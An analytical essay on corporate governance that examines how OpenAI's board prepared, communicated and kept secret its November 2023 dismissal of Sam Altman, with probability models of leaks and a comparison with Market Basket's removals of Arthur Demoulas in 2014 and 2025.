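A board has more bargaining power while a partner is negotiating an investment than an hour before dismissing a chief executive the partner trusts. During the negotiation, the board could get promises that apply to any change of chief executive, without suggesting that one is coming.

A supplier could agree to keep providing computing power on the same terms for, say, six months after a change of chief executive. Such an agreement might have mattered less in 2023, because Nadella had publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under Shear. But he also testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. If hundreds of researchers had moved to Microsoft, they and OpenAI would have needed the same scarce machines, and a written guarantee would have been useful to OpenAI.

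A limit on hiring would have helped the directors more. The partner could agree not to make offers to the staff as a group for 60 or 90 days after a dismissal, but still consider people who applied individually. American competition law restricts agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers, so lawyers would have to draft the clause narrowly and tie it to the partnership. The penalty for breaking it would also have to be large, since Microsoft was prepared to spend $25 billion to absorb the team. The clause would bind only the partner, so some of the staff could still go to other companies.

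The least demanding contract term would name one of the company's independent directors and a senior executive at the partner who can speak to each other without going through management. OpenAI's board had no established channel to Microsoft except the management team whose head it was trying to remove. The two contacts should talk a few times a year, so that their first conversation is not about a dismissal.

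The contract terms known from the trial mostly protect Microsoft. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%. If those terms still applied in November 2023, the directors would probably have needed Microsoft's approval for the merger they discussed with Anthropic. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI.

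Press accounts of these agreements mention no terms on notice of a dismissal, recruiting OpenAI's staff or a named contact on the board, though the full contracts may contain them. GeekWire noted that the exhibits it examined were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims.

After the crisis, Microsoft wanted better protection against surprises, and Nadella told Swisher that it would never get into such a situation again. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on its board. An observer hears what directors say in meetings, but the four directors had dismissed Altman by signing a document, so an observer might not have found out in time.

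A chief executive has little reason to use bargaining power on a clause that would make his own dismissal easier, so the independent directors would have to ask for it and check that it stayed in the final agreement. Altman handled much of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft himself. In February 2021, during talks over a new investment, he told Microsoft's team that OpenAI wanted to do everything it could to make them "commercially successful" and was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms.

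No single supplier now has as much leverage over OpenAI as Microsoft had in 2023. Under the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business. A further amendment in 2026 made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. Having more partners also means that a board planning a removal would have more of them to call, and any of them could warn the chief executive.

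## Explaining the decision to staff and the public

OpenAI's senior managers got even less warning than Microsoft did. Lightcap told staff the next day that the announcement "took us all by surprise", and the directors spoke to most of the executives only after the news was public. The directors had written a statement but seem not to have worked out how to answer questions about their reasons.

### What a communication plan contains

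A communication plan starts with an announcement of the decision, the main reason for it and the name of the person now in charge. Senior managers need a fuller account, because staff will bring them questions as soon as the news breaks. A staff meeting lets employees question the board directly. The directors also need to agree on answers to predictable questions, such as whether the chief executive broke the law and what will happen to people's shares. They have to choose a spokesperson and decide in what order to tell people.

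| Part of the plan | What OpenAI's board did |
|---|---|
| Announcement | Gave one general reason and no examples |
| Account for executives | Held a call after the announcement and declined to go into detail |
| Staff meeting | Left Sutskever to explain, and he talked about the company's mission |
| Expected questions | Answered in generalities, so Lightcap and later Shear used their own words |
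| Speaker | Never settled on one |
| Order | Murati on Thursday; Microsoft, Altman and Brockman just before the public on Friday; other executives afterwards |

The board could easily have improved the order by having two directors brief the executives while the other two told Altman. A leak at that point would have done the board very little harm, since all four directors had signed and Altman was about to find out.

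In the announcement OpenAI published, the directors also wrote that Brockman would stay at the company, "reporting to the CEO", and that they expected a "seamless transition". Brockman quit that night. The directors had evidently not asked him, and employees who saw them get this wrong had less reason to trust the rest of the announcement.

Sutskever was a sensible choice of speaker on Friday because the researchers knew and respected him, but by Monday he publicly regretted the decision he had explained to them. When Shear, whom the board had sent, called a staff meeting on Sunday night, about a dozen people came, and others filled the company's chat with middle-finger emojis, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

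### "Not consistently candid"

The directors said they removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. WilmerHale later judged this explanation accurate, but readers could not tell from it what Altman had done, because a lack of candour can mean anything from forgetting to mention something to lying about it.

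Boards usually thank a departing chief executive and blame nobody, so many readers took the board's criticism of Altman as a polite version of something much worse. DatacenterDynamics, a trade news site, ran a headline about Altman being accused of lying to the board. Members of a private WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives responded to the news with a stream of messages asking what he had done.

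Other people thought the dismissal was about the dangers of AI. The directors had encouraged this view by devoting much of their statement to OpenAI's mission. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Sutskever then told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees concluded that the board thought Altman was developing the technology too fast. Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024) reported that Toner rejected this kind of speculation six months later.

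On Friday, Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo answered "No." On Saturday, a memo from Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and any problem with safety practices as reasons for the firing. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) reproduced the memo in full. On Sunday, Shear also ruled out any specific disagreement about safety.

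Each denial may have been true. But the directors gave no explanation to replace the ones the denials ruled out, which left staff believing that they had lost their chief executive over a misunderstanding. Platformer judged at the time that the combined effect was "to all but exonerate Altman".

Lightcap's memo did the most harm because it redescribed the problem. The directors had accused Altman of not being candid with them, but Lightcap called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", which implies that both sides were responsible. He also told staff that management shared their concerns about the process. Lightcap was not a director and was relying on what the board had told the executives in several conversations. It is unclear whether any director saw the memo before he sent it.

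The part of Lightcap's sentence about safety was particularly awkward because several of the examples the directors later gave concern what Altman had told them about safety reviews. The sentence is defensible, since they complained that he had misinformed them, not that a product was dangerous. But an employee reading it would have assumed that safety had nothing to do with the matter. A director with a prepared answer could have said that the board was not calling any product unsafe, but that Altman had given it wrong information about how the company checked its products' safety.

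On Sunday the directors tried again to explain the decision. In a statement quoted by Field, they wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. People had been asking for an example for two days, but the directors only restated their complaint about his candour.

### The executives' ultimatum

On Friday afternoon about 15 executives crowded into a conference room for a call with the board. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the Star-Advertiser, the directors told them that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Somebody shouted that it was a coup. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their legal duties and told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." The executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned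 that night.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes an ultimatum with different terms. Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the dismissal or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit. This may have been the same meeting. If so, it matters which version is right, because under these terms an explanation would have been enough, whereas in the other version the executives had already made up their minds.

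The directors did not explain their decision or resign, and the executives did not all leave on Friday night. On Saturday Lightcap was still writing to staff on management's behalf, telling them that Murati had management's "full support as CEO". Altman's side set another deadline for 10am on Sunday, which also passed. The board therefore had more time to give its reasons than the deadlines suggested, probably most of the weekend.

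The board spent much of that time talking to Altman. Just before 8am on Saturday, D'Angelo and McCauley phoned him and asked him to help stabilise the company. They were worried about customers leaving and Google recruiting staff, so the call is understandable. But the day before, they had told 15 executives that he was a liar, and it is hard to persuade people of that while asking him to calm them down. By Sunday night Altman himself was confused, and he asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

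### Why the directors kept quiet

OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public. This was ordinary advice, because a company that makes a false and damaging statement about someone can face a defamation claim, and a dismissed chief executive may also sue over how the board treated him. As a public figure, Altman would have had to prove in an American court that the directors knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true. That is difficult to prove, but the directors had made it easier by checking so little. Toner testified that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files, according to Elizabeth Lopatto's trial log in The Verge.

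One section of Sutskever's memo, for example, accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had never asked Kwon. Under oath, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. If the directors had used this example on Friday's call, Kwon would have been on the line and could have confirmed or denied it in front of everyone.

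Legal caution does not explain what OpenAI's board did say, though. "He lied to us" is about the riskiest thing a board can say about a former chief executive, and it is unconvincing without details. The board would have been safer saying that Altman had not told it about a particular matter on a particular date, and showing the emails.

Others besides these four directors also preferred silence. After Altman's return, an investor friend urged him to get his name cleared, and he replied that OpenAI's new board "really want silence". Toner was also advised to keep quiet about the reasons for his removal while WilmerHale was investigating, and she did.

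The directors also worried about exposing the people who had talked to them. Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that in October 2023 two executives had described experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They used the phrase "psychological abuse", sent screenshots and said there was no point in giving him feedback. She did not name them, but the later testimony suggests they were Murati and Sutskever. Toner said both had since tried to play down what they told the board. She also said employees who had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to speak during the crisis, in case he came back and made their lives miserable.

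These fears were reasonable, and the directors owed their sources some protection. But much of the directors' case did not depend on anything these executives had told them.

### What Toner and McCauley said later

Two former directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), publicly set out their case for removing Altman in May 2024. In their Economist article, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, they used it to argue for regulation, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner gave more detail in a podcast interview the same week. OpenAI responded with a statement from Taylor, its new chair, who said he was disappointed in her (Fox Business, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*).

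Both women then gave depositions in Musk's lawsuit, which the jury heard in May 2026. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an exchange in which a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley and she agreed that each had played a part. By her account, Altman had:

- dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner later learned that it had approved only one
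- failed to tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that board's review
- failed to tell them about ChatGPT before its release
- claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave OpenAI's board
- claimed the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review

Toner also testified that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board, which learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. Toner also described an attempt in April 2023 to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that, in her view, did not meet the standard the board had agreed. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become a more active director.

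The accounts from 2024 and 2026 agree on the main points, which is mildly reassuring, although Toner and McCauley had plenty of time to settle on a common version. Zilis's testimony gives some support. She was on the board when ChatGPT came out and said the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about not hearing of it beforehand, but Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. Altman disputes at least one of the incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2023 that the story about McCauley and Toner differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

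The directors could have described three of the six incidents without relying on an informant. They knew first-hand that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT and that the search for new board members had stalled. Altman had made the claim about McCauley to Sutskever, so two of the four people who signed the dismissal could have compared their accounts and testified to it. The facts about the fund were in the board's own emails. Protecting Murati was a reason to leave out her screenshots, but the directors could have given several examples without them.

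### Would a full explanation have held the staff?

The board's refusal to explain the removal is a possible but unproven reason that it failed. The staff's letter was about process, Nadella complained that he never got a clear reason, and Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent". The staff might have stayed if the directors had given everyone a full explanation on Friday.

The decision was hard to explain because the case for it was an accumulation of small things. Toner told the jury that a "pattern of behavior", not any single action, had led to the dismissal. She had said in 2024 that Altman could always produce an innocent explanation for each incident. For instance, according to thezvi, he said that he did not benefit from the startup fund and that his ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

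A pattern of incidents persuades directors who have seen all of it more easily than staff who hear about one part. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each incident is twice as likely if he does as if he is merely busy and careless. Hearing about one incident doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, which leaves the engineer unconvinced. Six incidents raise the odds to 64 to 9, or about 88%. A director who has lived through all six can therefore be fairly confident that the chief executive misleads the board, but will sound petty when describing any one of them.

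Reading out the whole list would not fully solve this, because the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that nobody picked them to make a point. Staff could reasonably object that any chief executive would look bad if the board listed the six worst moments of several years. If they treated each incident as only 1.2 times as likely under a dishonest chief executive as under an honest one, all six would raise their estimate that the chief executive is dishonest from 10% to just 25%.

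A single serious offence is easier to explain. If Altman had stolen money, one document could have settled the matter in an afternoon. His directors needed people to listen for an hour and give them the benefit of the doubt, but people were shouting about a coup. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* goes through her account claim by claim. A fair-minded employee would probably have wanted to do the same, but nobody had the time that weekend.

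The staff may not have cared much about these complaints either. The examples that the directors could safely use were mostly about how Altman had treated the directors. An engineer who learned that the board had found out about ChatGPT on Twitter might have doubted the board. Toner testified that she was not surprised, since she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Hearing that Altman had undermined their own managers would probably have affected employees more. Murati testified, according to Khaleej Times, that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", but the directors could not use that evidence without her.

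By Monday, the people who knew the case against Altman best had also signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever had written the case, and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots. Neither had come to accept Altman's side of the story. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". A complete account of Altman's conduct would have explained to staff why he had to go, but it would not have settled whether the company would still exist in a month.

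Toner said in her interview that people inside OpenAI heard early on that either Altman would come back at once with a board of his choosing or the company would collapse. She pointed out that neither happened. But the directors had not described a credible third possibility to staff, and they needed to do so on Friday, before employees started assuming that their colleagues would leave.

Platformer was the most pessimistic, arguing that the board was "never going to win a fight" with Altman even if it had communicated well. It wrote this on the Monday of the crisis, when the letter was still gathering signatures and most of the evidence was still secret. Platformer may be right about the hundred or so employees who were most loyal to Altman. But if the board had shared two or three checkable facts on the first afternoon, employees who were waiting to see what others did might have had a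 reason to wait a few days longer.

The studies of succession plans do not help in choosing between these views. They did not separate boards that explained a dismissal from boards that kept quiet, so they do not estimate what an explanation is worth to investors or staff.

Comparing share prices after explained and unexplained dismissals would be hard to interpret, because boards are more likely to give a reason when it is simple and damning, such as fraud. If prices fell less after explained dismissals, the reason might only be investors' relief at losing a fraudster. A fair test would compare dismissals with similar causes, some explained and some not, but outsiders rarely learn the undisclosed causes. OpenAI's case is unusual because the reasons came out under oath, but one case cannot show how the staff would have reacted to hearing them earlier.

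### What the board could have said

The directors could have prepared a short account for executives and staff using only what they knew themselves:

- **The reason.** We removed Sam Altman because we can no longer rely on what he tells us.
- **What we are not alleging.** We are not accusing him of financial crime, and we are not saying that any product is unsafe.
- **Examples.** He did not tell us about ChatGPT before its release. He did not tell us that he owned the startup fund. He told one of us that Tasha McCauley wanted another director to leave, and she says she never said so.
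- **What happens next.** An outside investigator will hear his answer and report by a fixed date.
- **Your jobs and shares.** This is what Microsoft and the investors have agreed to.
- **What we will not discuss.** Employees spoke to us in confidence, and we will not identify them.

A lawyer might well have cut one of the examples, and Altman would have contested the one about McCauley. Promising an investigation after the dismissal also raises the question of why the board did not investigate first. The directors had no good answer, and could only have avoided this problem by checking more in October. Staff would have valued the line about jobs and shares most, but the directors could not have written it truthfully on 17 November because they had not asked Microsoft or the investors for anything.

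The board also needed someone to deliver the explanation. Murati would not defend the decision, and Toner's remark about destroying the company made her a poor choice after Friday afternoon. D'Angelo was probably the best of the four, since he ran a technology company and had started the email exchange about the fund. He could have met the executives in person at noon, while his colleagues were on the call with Altman, and brought printed copies of the emails.

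## Keeping the plan secret while preparing it

Most of the preparations OpenAI's directors could have made in the autumn of 2023 involved telling other people, any of whom could have warned Altman. The directors would have had to reveal the plan to find out whether a successor would defend the dismissal, or to ask Microsoft not to recruit the staff.

The directors expected their attempt to remove Altman to fail if he learned of it beforehand. Toner said on The TED AI Show that he would "pull out all the stops" if he had any inkling of it, so they told "essentially almost no one" except their lawyers. According to The Decoder, the four directors agreed that the dismissal had to be quick and take him by surprise. Quartz reported that they told only the legal team, but they also told Murati.

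### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever sent his 52-page memo about Altman to the three independent directors and nobody else on the board. Before that, he had shown it to no one else at OpenAI, except perhaps Murati. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. When a lawyer asked what harm a leak would do, he described his worry as "a generalized concern". He also sent the board a second memo, which criticized Brockman.

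In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including his colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he never discussed it with the other directors. He also listed another employee, Peter Welinder, as a witness, but to his knowledge nobody on the board spoke to Welinder. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

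Sutskever said that talking to McGrew had not occurred to him, and he attributed the "rushed" process to inexperience. The directors could reasonably have decided that talking to McGrew was too great a risk to secrecy, but nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests that they ever considered this.

Toner remembers several weeks of intensive discussion, while WilmerHale found that the board acted in haste. These accounts can both be right if the directors spent those weeks on whether to dismiss Altman and very little time on what would happen afterwards.

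It is less clear how long Sutskever had been collecting evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts it at about a year. In his deposition, he said only that he had considered removal for at least a year and that he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. A shorter period seems more likely, since Toner dates most of the board's conversations with the two executives to October.

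Keeping the group small also left few people to do the work. Sutskever, who had explained the dismissal to the staff on Friday, told the jury that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend. He did not know at first that Microsoft was preparing to absorb OpenAI's employees.

### What each extra person costs

Suppose each person who knows about a planned removal has an independent 3% chance of leaking it to the chief executive. The chance that n people all keep quiet is 0.97ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 17% for six people and 46% for twenty.

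About six people knew of the plan at OpenAI, counting the four directors, Murati and one lawyer. Thorough preparation could easily have raised that to twenty. The directors might also have told an outside successor and a backup, six of the employees mentioned in the memo, two investigators to interview them, two people at Microsoft, one at Thrive Capital and a communications adviser.

The 3% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

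| Chance that each person leaks | Six people know | Twenty people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 3% | 17% | 46% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |

Telling more people about the plan raises the risk of a leak, but their help can keep the removal from collapsing within a week. The plan stays secret 83% of the time with six people and 54% of the time with twenty. If a leak always defeats the removal, telling the extra fourteen is worthwhile when their help makes the removal at least about one and a half times as likely to hold once the board announces it (0.83 divided by 0.54).

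If an unprepared removal has a 20% chance of holding, preparation needs to raise that to about 31% to be worthwhile, which seems achievable. If the chief executive is unpopular and an unprepared removal would hold 70% of the time, preparation would have to raise the chance to 107%, which is impossible, so the board should keep quiet and act without that preparation. OpenAI's directors were surely much closer to the first case. They treated Altman's power as a reason for secrecy, but it also meant they needed help.

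### Who would have talked

The calculation assumes that all twenty people are equally likely to leak, but some are riskier to tell than others. Suppose eighteen of them each have a 1% chance of leaking and the other two, who are close to the chief executive, each have a 21% chance. The average is still 3%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 48%. If the board doesn't tell those two, the chance of a leak falls to 17%. Choosing the right people can matter as much as keeping the number down. At OpenAI, Nadella and Lightcap would have been risky people to tell, since both were working for Altman's return within two days of his dismissal.

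People also don't decide independently. If all twenty always made the same choice, the chance of a leak would be the same as for one person, 3% instead of 46%. Real groups fall somewhere in between, so the simple formula overstates the risk. But people confide in spouses and colleagues, so if a board tells twenty people, thirty may end up knowing.

Employees who fear the chief executive, as Toner said people at OpenAI did, have good reason to keep quiet about a plan to remove him. But if one of them suspects that he is about to find out anyway, the safest thing she can do is tell him first, and her colleagues can work that out too.

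The directors may have been more cautious with Murati than they needed to be. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters. She testified that she had not wanted Altman dismissed, so perhaps he talked about removal while she talked about her complaints. But if his account is even roughly right, she had known for some time what he wanted, and Altman apparently did not hear of it from her. In that case, waiting until Thursday to approach her would have done very little to keep the plan secret.

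The chance of a leak also depends on how long people know. If the 3% is each person's risk per week, six people who know for four weeks have a 52% chance of a leak, and twenty have a 91% chance. If six know for four weeks and the other fourteen join only for the last day, the chance is about 55%. Telling people late therefore adds little risk, and it suits those who can do useful work in a day, such as a communications adviser. A successor probably needs longer to decide whether to defend the dismissal, as the directors found with Murati.

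### What a leak could have cost

The directors could have lost their majority. All four had to vote for the dismissal, so Altman needed to change only one mind.

Altman might also have got rid of one of the four, and there are signs he was already trying. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. By her account, reported by Hetzner, Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while those directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. Removing a director also took four votes. Altman and Brockman had two, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point expressed support for Toner leaving. With his vote, they would still have been one short, which may be why it mattered so much whether McCauley had really said Toner should go. Altman's side disputes that story.

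Without Toner, the other three would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors. But if an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three against three. As far as anyone knows, all of this happened before Altman suspected that his job was at risk. A chief executive who suspected it would have had strong reason to try harder.

A leak would also have hurt the people who had confided in the board, because Altman would still have been their boss. The danger drops sharply once the directors have signed the dismissal.

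### A plan for any sudden absence

Directors can do some of the preparation openly if they do it before they are thinking of dismissing anyone. Adopting an emergency succession plan then gives them an ordinary reason to choose a successor, agree terms with partners and decide who controls the bank accounts. Egon Zehnder, an executive search firm, advises boards to raise succession on a new chief executive's first day, because that is the only time the subject is impersonal.

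The same plan can include draft announcements for departures such as death, illness, resignation and dismissal. A communications adviser can write all of them without knowing which one the board will need. Dismissal is common enough to belong on the list. In Egon Zehnder's analysis of 191 chief executives who left very large companies between 2014 and 2023, nearly 30% of the changes were major disruptions. In 27% of those, or about 8% of all departures, the board had pushed out the chief executive over ethical lapses. Egon Zehnder sells succession advice, which may bias its figures, but a board could plan for a much rarer event without arousing suspicion.

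In the example of twenty people, a standing plan could cover the successor, the reserve, the adviser and the three outsiders at Microsoft and Thrive. The directors would then need to tell only fourteen people the secret, which would reduce the chance of a leak from 46% to 35%.

A chief executive who reads the plan can befriend the person it names or push for someone else. Egon Zehnder describes chief executives who promote a favoured candidate, often one who resembles them, or keep directors from getting to know the internal candidates.

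Some parts of a plan work even if the chief executive knows about them. A chief executive gains little from learning that only the board can re-employ anyone it has dismissed, or that a supplier has promised to keep providing computing power. But if the independent directors privately choose a separate successor in case of dismissal, they still have to keep that name secret, which is much less to hide than the whole plan.

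Altman had run OpenAI for years by October 2023, so a sudden interest in who might replace him would also have looked like preparation to remove him. A yearly succession review would have given the directors an excuse to discuss replacements, but only if they had started it earlier.

Announcements drafted in advance can't include the examples and answers that OpenAI's directors lacked, because those depend on the specific case. A draft dismissal notice could also leak without the others and look like evidence of a plot, especially if it was the only draft updated recently.

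### Meetings without the chief executive

Directors who meet regularly without the chief executive don't attract attention when they meet to discuss removing him. One board chair told Egon Zehnder that new chief executives hear from the start that the non-executive directors will talk without them, and that the whole board will discuss succession at least once a year.

Besides hiding their planning, such a routine could have helped OpenAI's directors get to know one another. Sutskever said that before he took his concerns to Toner, he had not talked with her "too frequently" in 2023, and he did not see McCauley often either. Directors who barely know each other have to work out whether they can trust one another while deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. If the independent directors had also interviewed a few senior managers in private every year, they could have asked McGrew or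 Welinder about Altman without it seeming strange.

OpenAI's chairman was Brockman, Altman's closest ally on the board, so the independent directors would have had to choose one of themselves to lead these meetings. They also needed Sutskever's vote, but he was an employee, and his arrival at a meeting of independent directors would have been conspicuous. Holding the meetings routinely also wouldn't keep the plan secret if someone attending reported back to the chief executive. Some chief executives would resent the meetings and share less with the board, and OpenAI's directors were already complaining about how little Altman told them.

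### Paid leave during an inquiry

A board can put a chief executive on paid leave rather than dismiss him, giving his powers to someone else and hiring investigators, as directors of the supermarket chain Market Basket did in 2025. Most of the checking can then wait until the leave is public. In the example, the six employees and two investigators would no longer need to know beforehand. With a standing plan as well, the number of people who know beforehand would fall back to six and the chance of a leak to 17%.

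Leave is also easier on the staff, who have to wait for a report rather than accept that their chief executive has gone for good. The board does not have to prove its case immediately, and the chief executive gets to answer the allegations, which Altman did not get to do.

But the delay also gives the chief executive time to organise. Altman needed only a weekend, while WilmerHale's review took about three months. Had the directors waited for the review before dismissing him, he would still have been chief executive in name during that time. Unless they had also removed him from the board, he would have kept his vote and his claim to see board papers. They could have ordered him not to contact staff, but the main penalty for disobeying would have been dismissal, which they were trying to postpone.

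Investors were unlikely to complete the share sale while lawyers were investigating the chief executive's honesty, so a long inquiry would have left employees waiting months for their money and blaming the directors. Murati was the obvious person to run the company in the meantime, but she wanted Altman to stay.

A board that puts its chief executive on leave pending an inquiry also has to be willing to act on what the inquiry finds. Sutskever testified that he thought the appropriate action was "Termination", and Toner said that all four directors had concluded that they could not believe what Altman told them. Because they had already decided, an inquiry would have been a pretence, and the staff might well have noticed. If the investigators had then reported, as WilmerHale later did, that his conduct did not mandate removal, the directors would have had to take him back or dismiss him with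 a weaker case than before. Leave would have made more sense in October, when the executives first complained to the directors and the directors could still have changed their minds.

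## Other boards that removed or lost a strong chief executive

Market Basket, a supermarket chain with 90 stores in New England and more than 30,000 employees, has tried twice to remove the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Its board dismissed him in June 2014, but he was back by the end of that summer. When a later board put him on leave in 2025, it had that earlier failure as a warning, which OpenAI's directors lacked. The two attempts are the closest available comparison of removing a chief executive before and after learning to prepare for it.

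The best account of both episodes comes from a lawsuit over the second, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The judge, Laster (2026), set out the facts after a three-day trial with nearly 500 exhibits in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. He had to decide whether the directors had acted in good faith, so his ruling is a better guide to what they did than to why the staff reacted as they did.

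### Market Basket's failure in 2014

Demoulas had run the company profitably since 2008 but had little patience for directors. In 2014 a relative changed sides in a long family feud and gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, and the new board majority fired him.

Their stated reason was that he had failed to give the board information, appear before it or meet its members when asked. OpenAI's directors made much the same complaint about Altman nine years later. Both complaints were about how the chief executive had treated the board, and few people other than the directors cared much about that.

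The 2014 board had successors ready and immediately named two outsiders, Felicia Thornton and James Gooch, as joint chief executives, but neither had any following in the stores. Most employees walked out, customers stayed away, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy.

Demoulas said he had nothing to do with the walkout. Laster did not believe him, noting that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

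In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy out the cousins, and in August the two sides agreed on $1.6 billion, which the buyers borrowed. The directors who fired him never changed their minds, but he returned as chief executive because the owners who backed them sold. Altman could not return this way because nobody could buy control of OpenAI's nonprofit, so his supporters had to get the directors to leave.

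### What the directors prepared in 2025

After the buyout, each sister owned about 20% of the company, Demoulas owned 28%, and a family trust held the rest. The sisters felt shut out. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outside directors on the board: the investor Steven Collins, the corporate lawyer Jay Hachigian and Michael Keyes, who worked in property.

In spring 2024 Hachigian wrote down four options, including doing nothing and selling the company. Under the heading "Effect Succession Now" he listed bad publicity, lawsuits and serious disruption to the stores as possible consequences, and judged that the risk of disruption would be higher if they waited. OpenAI's directors seem never to have discussed how much damage they would accept.

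That August the directors gave Demoulas five written requests. They asked for budgets, a vote on building projects above $10 million, presentations from other managers, no company celebration of the 2014 walkout, and his help in finding a qualified successor instead of one of his children. He did almost nothing in response. At a meeting in January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him, and two said they would in some circumstances.

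Demoulas therefore knew months ahead that his job was in danger, and why. The directors kept only the timing and details secret, whereas OpenAI's directors had also hidden the complaint. Disclosing the complaint had the disadvantage of giving Demoulas time to prepare too, but it also gave him a chance to respond and gave the board a documented record of what it had asked for.

Eight days after that meeting, Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of one of the sisters, whether he would serve as interim chief executive if they needed one. Later in January, Hachigian and Collins asked a recently retired executive whether the staff would walk out again if anything happened to Demoulas, and the executive doubted they would.

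In April, two sources told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to choose sides. The directors also learned that he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses, about $500 each, to thank them for 2014. The board hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and, through the firm, three public relations firms. It also began editing draft suspension letters and press statements.

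One of the four remaining directors, Bill Shea, was a close friend of Demoulas. On 16 May the other three formed an executive committee without Shea, to keep information from him and Demoulas. Shea objected that the committee seemed designed to do this.

Far more people knew of these preparations than of OpenAI's, and Shea could have warned Demoulas twelve days before anything happened. But a warning would have done less harm than at OpenAI, where the removal needed all four directors' votes. The sisters held 61% of the votes and could replace a director who wavered.

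### The second removal

On 28 May 2025 Hachigian and Collins hand-delivered letters suspending Demoulas on full pay pending an investigation, together with his two chief lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law. The company issued a press release that day, and all three directors gave interviews citing "credible allegations" that the suspended group was organising a walkout.

Suspending the lieutenants was probably the most important difference from 2014. In the threshold model described earlier, they were among the people who would act first and draw in the rest. After the suspension, the two still visited more than 25 company sites that spring and summer to rally employees, but they were now trespassing and no longer in charge. The visits continued until the company obtained a court order against them.

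Demoulas also hired a publicist, whose firm set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details. Death threats followed. In August a newspaper column called for a boycott, and the campaign promoted it.

Keyes, one of the directors, told a reporter that Demoulas had reportedly said he would "rather burn it all down" than not be in charge. At trial Keyes admitted that he had heard this second-hand and did not know from whom. The directors had three public relations firms, but Keyes still made the kind of unchecked allegation that OpenAI's directors were afraid to make.

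Quinn Emanuel interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. On 2 September it reported that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board fired him. The inquiry was hardly neutral, because the firm had advised the directors since before the suspension and later represented them in court. Laster still gave the report some weight because Demoulas and his lawyers never disputed its conclusions.

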